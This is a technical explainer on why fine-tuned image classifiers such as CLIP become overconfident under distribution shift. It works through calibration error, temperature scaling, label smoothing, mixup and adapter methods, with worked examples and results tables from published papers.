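# Why fine-tuned vision models become overconfident under distribution shift, and how mixup and label smoothing reduce it

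## Confidence, calibration and the two changes to training

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list and gives a probability that its choice is right. That probability matters wherever a person or another system can take over from the classifier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is wrong but confident, the doctor doesn't get the case. This is more likely under distribution shift, which means that the images a classifier is used on differ from those it learned from, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Accuracy then tends to fall, and in many models confidence falls by less.

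Engineers now build many classifiers by fine-tuning large pretrained models, which means training them further on labelled images for one task. Standard fine-tuning uses hard labels, which assign probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. Label smoothing and mixup are small changes to training that use soft labels, which leave some probability for other classes. How much they reduce a fine-tuned model's overconfidence depends a good deal on the model and the data.

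### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model classifies photographs as dog, cat or fox, and gives one photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model predicts "dog", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.844.

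The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities. Doubling the original logits to 6, 2 and 0 widens the gaps and raises the confidence to 0.980, but the prediction is still "dog". A model's confidence can therefore rise or fall across a whole test set without any prediction changing.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, and for classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. With a label that gives class $k$ the probability $y_k$, it is

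$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

For a hard label, this simplifies to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. It reaches zero only when the correct class has probability 1, which no finite logits can produce, so training can keep widening the gaps between logits long after the prediction is right.

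### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this directly, since a finite test set rarely holds many images with precisely the same confidence. The standard workaround is to sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

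$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. For example, suppose a model classifies 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 42 right, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, so that bin has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, which some papers report as 12%.

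The bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had given those 60 images a confidence of 0.5 and still got 42 right, the ECE would again be 0.12, but the model would be underconfident. Gaps in opposite directions also don't cancel, so a model that is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another can have a large ECE even if its average confidence equals its accuracy. The direction of the error can be found by comparing average confidence with accuracy, or by looking at the bins. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, add a second measure for this reason, the overconfidence error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the bin's confidence. It is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108 in the original example and zero in the underconfident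 version.

The choice of bins can also change ECE, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that it is sensitive to small test sets. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, while Oh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, use 10, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. With 1,000 equally common classes, a program that guessed at random and always reported a confidence of 0.001 would be very well calibrated, which is why ECE should be reported with accuracy.

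### Temperature scaling and the early evidence of overconfidence

Overconfidence and its link to distribution shift were known before researchers looked closely at fine-tuned image-text models. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Guo and colleagues found that larger networks and weaker regularisation (restraints on how closely a model fits its training data) were associated with worse calibration, but they did not claim that these caused it.

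In theory, cross-entropy averaged over all possible data is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But a large network is fitted only to its training set, so lowering cross-entropy there may not make its probabilities accurate on new data. In one of the training runs that Guo and colleagues tracked, cross-entropy on test images rose late in training and the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network classified more images correctly while its probabilities got worse.

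Two of their models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection described below, and then fine-tuned, one on 200 species of birds and the other on 196 models of car. The ECE was 9.2% on the birds and 4.3% on the cars, with test images from the same source as the training images.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which leaves the trained model alone and divides all its logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

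$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. One picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on images held out from training. For the bird classifier, this cut ECE from 9.2% to 1.9%. But the same $T$ applies to every image, and Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution.

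Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, for every method they tried. For a ResNet-50 on distorted ImageNet photographs, the median ECE was 0.102 without correction and 0.072 after temperature scaling. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to the distorted ones. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures alone do not establish that the model was overconfident. The results on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, do suggest overconfidence. Temperature scaling spread the model's probabilities more evenly across the classes, and the median ECE under distortion fell from 0.127 to 0.049. Softer predictions could hardly have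 helped that much unless the original ones were too confident.

### Pretraining, CLIP and fine-tuning

For years, researchers usually pretrained vision models on ImageNet classification. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. In each batch, training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

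This gives a classifier with no task-specific training, known as a zero-shot model. One writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and computes its text embedding. For a new image, one computes the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, between the image embedding and each text embedding. Multiplying these similarities by a scale that CLIP learned during pretraining gives the logits, which a softmax converts to probabilities. The scale strongly affects confidence. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, where a difference of 0.03 in similarity makes one class about 20 times as probable as another. The best zero-shot CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

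Fine-tuning starts from those pretrained parameters and does use the labelled images. In the simplest version, engineers add a classification layer on top of the image network and update all the parameters to lower cross-entropy on hard labels. This raises accuracy on the task, but Oh and colleagues found that it makes calibration on shifted images much worse.

### ImageNet and its five shifted test sets

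ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, including dog breeds and household objects. Researchers mostly report results on its 50,000-image validation set, and "test set" in their papers usually means those images. They are the in-distribution test set for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Five other collections show ImageNet classes under different conditions. Oh and colleagues, among others, use all five.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift of the three. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built it by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it, which they attributed to slightly harder images. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020), contains paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions, which ImageNet's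 original annotators were told to exclude. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, 2019) built ImageNet-Sketch by running image searches for black-and-white sketches of every class and removing the wrong results by hand.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only natural photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. A model that makes similar mistakes will therefore have very low accuracy on ImageNet-A, and almost any confidence in its predictions will be too high. The ObjectNet dataset removes helpful context. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random.

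| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Accuracy of models trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | ResNet-152: 67.0%, against 78.3% on the original set |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | ResNet-50: 36.1%, against 92.1% on ordinary photographs of the same classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | DenseNet-121: about 2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | AlexNet: 12.0% |
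| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 of its 313 classes | Several models: a drop of 40–45% |

The rows use different models, so they give only a rough idea of difficulty. "Shifted" here means shifted relative to the fine-tuning data. The 400 million internet images used to train CLIP very probably included plenty of cartoons and sketches, which ImageNet mostly lacks, so fine-tuning on ImageNet can make a model worse at images it once handled well.

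Every image in ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch has a correct answer among the model's classes. So does every image from the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which Barbu and colleagues used to compare models trained on ImageNet. Images from unfamiliar classes are a separate problem, although many papers call both kinds "out-of-distribution". Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence even though they belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One shows a *T. rex*, but ImageNet's only dinosaur class is triceratops. Every prediction on such an image is wrong, so accuracy and ECE are of little use. The model should have low confidence, or at least lower confidence than on familiar classes.

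### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing changes the labels and leaves the images as they are. Roschewitz and colleagues, who trace it to work by Szegedy and others in 2016, give the soft label as

$$y' = (1 - e)\,y + \frac{e}{K}$$

where $y$ is the hard label and $e$ a small number, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With $e = 0.1$ and the three classes above, a dog's label changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the correct class gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. Every dog gets the same soft label, however clear or blurred the photograph. Thulasidasan and colleagues use a slight variant that shares $e$ among the wrong classes only. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with two classes and $e = 0.1$ the correct class gets 0.90 where the formula above would give it 0.95.

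Mixup changes the images too. It draws two training examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and trains on their weighted average:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a dog image and a cat image pixel by pixel, weighting them 70% and 30%, and gives the result the label (0.7, 0.3, 0). The remaining 0.3 goes to the other class in the image, whereas label smoothing would spread it evenly across classes. If both images belong to the same class, the label stays hard. With balanced classes, this happens in about one pair in a thousand when there are 1,000 classes and in half of all pairs when there are two.

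During training, mixup repeatedly draws the weight $\lambda$ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric over the numbers between 0 and 1. When α is small, most draws land near 0 or 1, so most mixed images look almost like one of their two sources. At α = 0 mixup is the same as ordinary training, and at very large α every image becomes a nearly even blend. Thulasidasan and colleagues report that α between 0.1 and 0.4 gave the best classification results in the original mixup experiments, and that high values led to underfitting.

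Both methods act only during training. At test time the model sees unmixed images, and one can still apply temperature scaling to its logits.

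## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet: confidence far above accuracy on shifted images

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on ImageNet and lowers it on most of the shifted test sets, but its confidence on the shifted images stays high. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by comparing accuracy with average confidence before and after fine-tuning. They were mainly studying weight averaging, which combines the parameters of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and they measured confidence because an overconfident model can dominate the average. They also fine-tuned CLIP with mixup and label smoothing.

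### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, whose image network is a transformer that splits each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This model is smaller than the CLIP model that reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training. They trained it on ImageNet for 10 epochs, or passes through the training images, and tested it on ImageNet and the five shifted sets described earlier.

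The zero-shot model was close to calibrated. After fine-tuning, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy, especially on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model classified 37% of the images correctly but had an average confidence above 70%.

Overconfidence is probably worst on ImageNet-A, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet may well make some of the same mistakes. But the zero-shot model classified half of these photographs correctly and was much better calibrated on them, so hard images can't be the whole explanation.

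Temperature scaling helped only a little on these images. Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature on ImageNet, which brought the fine-tuned model's average confidence there roughly into line with its accuracy of about 80%. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was still above 60%. The temperature suited the error rate on ImageNet, and the error rate on ImageNet-A is more than three times as high.

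This evidence consists of scatter plots of average confidence and accuracy, with one point for each model and test set, and does not include ECE. The plots still show that the fine-tuned model was badly overconfident on ImageNet-A. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it must have been at least 0.33 there. The plots are weaker evidence that the zero-shot model was well calibrated, because a small gap can result from overconfidence on some images offsetting underconfidence on others.

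### What mixup and label smoothing changed

Lin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with label smoothing, with mixup, and with both. All three versions were less overconfident than the standard one, on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the average confidences, so it is hard to say how much each method contributed.

Flipping the training images, rotating them or changing their colours did not reduce the overconfidence. These common augmentations vary the images but keep the hard labels, so more varied images are evidently not enough by themselves. This suggests that mixup helps because of its soft labels, but mixup also blends the images, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

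The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, hard labels | Fine-tuned, label smoothing | Fine-tuned, mixup | Fine-tuned, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.8 | 48.5 |
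| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and 9 on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but lowered it by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning reduced average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 4.3 points. Mixup recovered 3.0 of those points, leaving the model 1.3 points below the zero-shot model.

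Mixup narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by both lowering confidence and raising accuracy. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 7.0 points higher with mixup than with hard labels. The original gap was more than 33 points, so better accuracy alone would have closed at most about a fifth of it, and any further narrowing had to come from lower confidence.

Nearly all of the change from label smoothing was in confidence. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and fell by 2.3 on ImageNet-R. The average gain of half a point across the shifted sets is too small to rely on. Lin and colleagues tried four smoothing strengths between 0.05 and 0.20, and the shifted average ranged from 53.6% to 54.3%, against 53.8% with hard labels. The table shows the best of the four. They did not tune mixup, and its gain of 3.0 points is much larger than the spread across smoothing strengths.

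The zero-shot and hard-label columns come from an earlier paper by Wortsman and others, whose training settings Lin and colleagues copied. The table has no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### Why the errors are confident: a model with five features

A classifier can lose accuracy without becoming overconfident if its confidence also falls. A small mathematical model by Lin and colleagues helps explain why confidence may not fall. They built it to study why combining models improves accuracy, and they use it in an appendix to illustrate overconfidence.

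The model separates stable features from spurious ones. For example, suppose a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. An animal's shape is stable because it indicates the class in any setting. The background is spurious because, although the training photographs always show cows on grass and camels on sand, a dog can stand on grass too.

In the simplest version there are three classes, and the classifier uses two stable features and three spurious ones. Each feature adds 1 to the logit of the class it points to. In the training data all five point to the correct class, so every training image has the logits (5, 0, 0), with the correct class first. (The model also has a little random noise, which is left out here.)

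Under distribution shift, the stable features still point to the correct class. Each spurious feature stays linked to the class with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, it points to one of the three classes uniformly at random, possibly the correct one. It therefore points to the correct class with probability $1 - 2p/3$ and to each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

The classifier is certain to be wrong only if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, because they then outweigh the two stable ones by 3 to 2. This has probability $2p^3/27$. If all three point to wrong classes but split two to one, the correct class ties with a wrong one at 2, and the classifier is right half the time. Ties have probability $2p^3/9$. The accuracy is therefore

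$$1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2p^3}{9} = 1 - \frac{5p^3}{27}$$

This is the result in the paper's appendix. The main text has $1 - p^3/9$, which allows for the ties but leaves out the cases where the classifier is certain to be wrong.

We calculated the numbers below for $p = 0.9$, a severe shift in which each spurious feature points to the correct class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3. The last two columns give the classifier's confidence with the original logits and with all logits multiplied by 5.

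| Where the three spurious features point | Share of images | Logits, correct class first | Prediction | Confidence | Confidence, logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the correct class | 6.4% | (5, 0, 0) | Right | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Two to the correct class, one to a wrong class | 28.8% | (4, 1, 0) | Right | 93.6% | Over 99.9% |
| One to each class | 21.6% | (3, 1, 1) | Right | 78.7% | Over 99.9% |
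| One to the correct class, two to the same wrong class | 21.6% | (3, 2, 0) | Right | 70.5% | 99.3% |
| Two to one wrong class, one to the other | 16.2% | (2, 2, 1) | Right half the time | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| All to the same wrong class | 5.4% | (2, 3, 0) | Wrong | 70.5% | 99.3% |

Accuracy is 86.5% at either scale because the predictions don't change, but average confidence rises from about 76% to 92%. The classifier therefore goes from clearly underconfident to overconfident.

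Training increases the scale of the logits. On a training image, the logits (5, 0, 0) already give the correct class a probability of 98.7%, but the cross-entropy on a hard label is still about 0.013. Multiplying the logits by 5 brings it almost to zero. No training image has a misleading spurious feature, so a larger scale lowers the loss on every one of them. (Logits also grow under cross-entropy in real networks, including small ones trained on top of a frozen CLIP.) The larger scale does harm on shifted images, but the training loss doesn't include any of those.

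Temperature scaling on held-out images from the training source wouldn't help here. The classifier would get all of those images right, so the best temperature would make it even more confident. The ImageNet case is less extreme because the fine-tuned model makes some mistakes there, so a fitted temperature does lower its confidence. But we can't infer much from those mistakes about how often the model will be wrong on ImageNet-A.

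The table also shows why some confident errors are hard to correct. The classifier is right when the logits are (3, 2, 0) and wrong when they are (2, 3, 0), but its confidence is the same in both cases. Rescaling the logits can bring average confidence closer to accuracy, but it changes both confidences equally, so it can't distinguish the error from the correct prediction.

Label smoothing limits the scale of the logits. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.933. If training could change only the scale, the loss would be lowest when the logits on training images were about (3.3, 0, 0). Average confidence on the shifted images would then be about 67%, far below the accuracy of 86.5%, so label smoothing would have prevented overconfidence but caused considerable underconfidence. The limit depends on the smoothing strength and the number of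 classes, not on how much the images shift after training.

The five-feature model predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size. In this model, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of images the classifier is certain to get wrong, however large the scale. This limit is 5.4 points at $p = 0.9$ and 7.4 points at $p = 1$, where every link is broken. The real gap on ImageNet-A was more than 33 points.

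A classifier that relies on many more spurious features can fail much more often. Lin and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit perfectly in training. A network trained on it got 71% of test images right when $p$ was 0.70 and 26% when $p$ was 0.90. These results concern accuracy and do not test the explanation for confidence.

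It is harder to establish whether fine-tuned CLIP works like this, because nobody can list the features a large network uses, let alone count the spurious ones. Lin and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions behind some predictions and found that the pretrained and fine-tuned models relied on different regions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes which features matter, but it does not show that each feature adds one point to a logit.

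### Feature distortion

Another explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained network's features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer. They also used CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Fine-tuning was more accurate on ImageNet itself (81.7% against 79.7%) but much less accurate on ImageNet-A (27.8% against 45.7%). Across ten shifted test sets, including several that don't involve ImageNet, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

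Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the network's features for images like the training images but leaves them mostly unchanged for other images. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the others. They proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network trained with squared error to predict a number.

A small example of our own shows the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already produced a feature equal to this sum. The head multiplies this feature by a number $v$, which starts at 0. $x_2$ is 0 in all the training examples.

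Linear probing leaves the feature alone and learns $v = 1$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning can also change the feature, but the training examples only provide a reason to change the part that depends on $x_1$. The feature becomes $b_1 x_1 + x_2$, and training stops once $v b_1 = 1$. If the steps are very small, $b_1$ and $v$ grow together in such a way that $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. This gives $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$, so the fine-tuned network computes roughly

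$$x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$$

It makes no error on the training data, but the part that depends on $x_2$ is now 21% too small, although the pretrained feature was perfect.

The problem arises when fine-tuning starts with a head that is far from a good solution. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuned everything. This raised average accuracy on the ten shifted sets to 68.9%, higher than either training only the head (linear probing) or fine-tuning alone, with no loss of average accuracy on ordinary test images. Stopping fine-tuning early was much less effective. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned in the same way.

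In the same study, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a set of animal photographs moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small. Training the head first had a larger effect, making both movements about 20 times smaller.

The theorem applies to a head that starts at random or at zero. A CLIP head can instead start from the text embeddings of the class names, which already classify images well, and this should reduce the distortion. The fine-tuned model in the study by Lin and colleagues did reach 36.7% on ImageNet-A, well above the 27.8% here, but the two training procedures also differ in other ways.

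Feature distortion explains lost accuracy well, but it explains much less about confidence. The theorem is about squared error in a network that outputs a single number, not softmax probabilities. In the small example, the output on unfamiliar inputs is too small, and if a classifier's logits shrank like that, its confidence would fall.

If feature distortion also caused the overconfidence, limiting it should improve calibration as reliably as it improves accuracy. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compares standard fine-tuning with the version that trains the head first. It measures calibration by root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight than ECE to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

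When a CLIP model was fine-tuned on sketches from DomainNet and tested on clip art, paintings and photographs, training the head first raised accuracy on the shifted images from 45% to 80% and reduced calibration error from 0.36 to 0.11. On Living17, where the shifted test images show different kinds of animal from the same 17 groups, accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but calibration error also rose, from 0.07 to 0.13. On the shifted versions of CIFAR-10, calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.11.

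This error measure captures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the models on Living17 and CIFAR-10 may have become more overconfident or more underconfident. Either way, Trivedi and colleagues show that a method can recover much of the lost accuracy while widening that gap.

### Fine detail as a shortcut

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, attribute this overconfidence to spurious high-frequency features. An image can be broken down into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur, sharp edges and camera noise. They argue that networks use fine detail as a shortcut to very confident predictions, and that distribution shifts mostly change this detail, so the predictions become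 wrong but stay confident.

Their remedy is to remove much of the fine detail from 5% of the training images, selected anew in each epoch. They split each selected image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns and coarsely round the strengths of those patterns, as JPEG compression does. This filtering can leave a model underconfident on ordinary images, so whenever a training update would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images, they remove the part responsible.

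They tested this on networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for tasks with real distribution shifts. Camelyon17 involves recognising tumour tissue, and its test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images. iWildCam involves identifying animals photographed by cameras in new places. The table shows ECE on the shifted test images, in per cent.

| Training method | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
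|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, hard labels | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| Label smoothing | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Mixup | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Dual focal loss | 2.7 | 7.0 |

The full method includes dual focal loss, which replaces cross-entropy and accounts for how close the strongest wrong class comes to the correct one. On Camelyon17, the full method had an ECE of 2.4%, and dual focal loss without filtering gave nearly all of its improvement over cross-entropy. Mixup did almost as well, though it doesn't specifically target fine detail. Filtering seems to matter more on iWildCam, where a version with filtering but without the second step reached an ECE of 2.6%.

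On CIFAR-10, with a network trained from scratch, filtering without the second step gave an ECE of 9.8% on corrupted images, compared with 22.6% for cross-entropy. On ordinary test images, it gave 11.5%, compared with about 4.2% for cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues attribute such increases to underconfidence. Accuracy on the corrupted images hardly changed. Lowering confidence everywhere could produce the same pattern, so the improvement under shift doesn't prove that the network had stopped relying on misleading detail.

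Zhang and colleagues acknowledge smaller gains on Office-Home, where the shift is between art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. This shift resembles those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch more than a change of hospital or camera does. They did not test CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.

There is separate evidence that networks trained on ImageNet use shortcuts of this general kind. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) found that, for some classes, a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, was enough for a network to recognise the class. This was true of both convolutional networks and transformers. Most of these sets corresponded to textures, but a shortcut can also correspond to a simple shape or colour, so "high-frequency" is too narrow a description.

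Wang and colleagues found that these shortcuts can help on shifted test sets that largely keep the original textures. They hurt on renditions and sketches, where the textures are missing or different. This could explain some of the 12 points CLIP lost on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning. But CLIP lost only 1.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch, whose black-and-white drawings have even less of the original texture, so texture is unlikely to be the only cause.

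Wang and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. Texture shortcuts are an example of the spurious features in the five-feature model, and they help explain which images a network gets wrong. The high confidence of those errors also depends on training with hard labels, which keeps increasing the scale of the logits as long as the shortcuts work on the training images.

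## Small adapters on a frozen CLIP: how cross-entropy widens the gaps between class scores

Fine-tuning all of CLIP changes both its features and the scale of its logits, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to overconfidence. Engineers can also adapt CLIP with less compute by freezing its two pretrained networks and training a small number of added parameters. The features then change much less, but calibration on shifted images still tends to get worse. The cross-entropy loss explains much of this decline.

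### Why the gaps keep growing

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. For cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit of class $k$ is the predicted probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

The dog photograph from earlier has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox, which give gradients of −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Each step moves the logits against their gradients, so the dog logit rises and the other two fall, even though the prediction is already right. At logits of 6, 2 and 0, the gradient on the dog logit is smaller, at −0.020, but still negative. It reaches zero at a finite gap between the logits only if the label is soft.

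One way to widen the gaps is to multiply all the logits by a number $s$ slightly above 1. The effect on the loss, starting from $s = 1$, is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. This is the average logit, weighted by probability, minus the correct one. On a correctly classified image the correct logit is the largest, so the result is negative and a larger scale lowers the loss. For the dog it is −0.35. This works on every correctly classified image at once, and the model doesn't have to learn anything new about the images.

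If the photograph showed a cat, the result would be +1.65, enough to outweigh four correct predictions like the one above. Errors on training images therefore limit the scale, which settles roughly where the model's confidence matches its accuracy on those images. A model that fits nearly all of its training images ends up close to 100% confident, whatever its accuracy on other images.

### Calibration after adapting CLIP

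In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) compared this effect across three ways of adapting CLIP. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images. Adapters add small trainable parts that act on CLIP's image or text embeddings. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each test image, without labels.

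The prompts and adapters were trained on 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. The table gives percentages averaged over ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last column shows a correction explained below.

| Method | What it learns | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 40.6 | 7.2 | – |
| CoOp | One prompt for all images | 40.9 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
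| CoCoOp | A prompt that varies with the image | 43.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| TaskRes | A correction to each class's text embedding | 41.2 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| CLIP-Adapter | Extra layers after CLIP's networks | 34.1 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| TIP-Adapter | A store of labelled examples to compare images with | 41.5 | 19.0 | 8.1 |
| TPT | A prompt for each test image | 43.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 |

(The 15.4 is the average of TPT's results on the four test sets. The paper's summary gives 16.7, which doesn't match them.)

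Every method had a higher ECE than the zero-shot model, and all but CLIP-Adapter were more accurate. CoCoOp's ECE rose by only half a percentage point. With the larger ViT-B/16 image network, MaPLe, which tunes prompts for both images and text, had a slightly lower ECE than the zero-shot model (4.1% against 4.8%).

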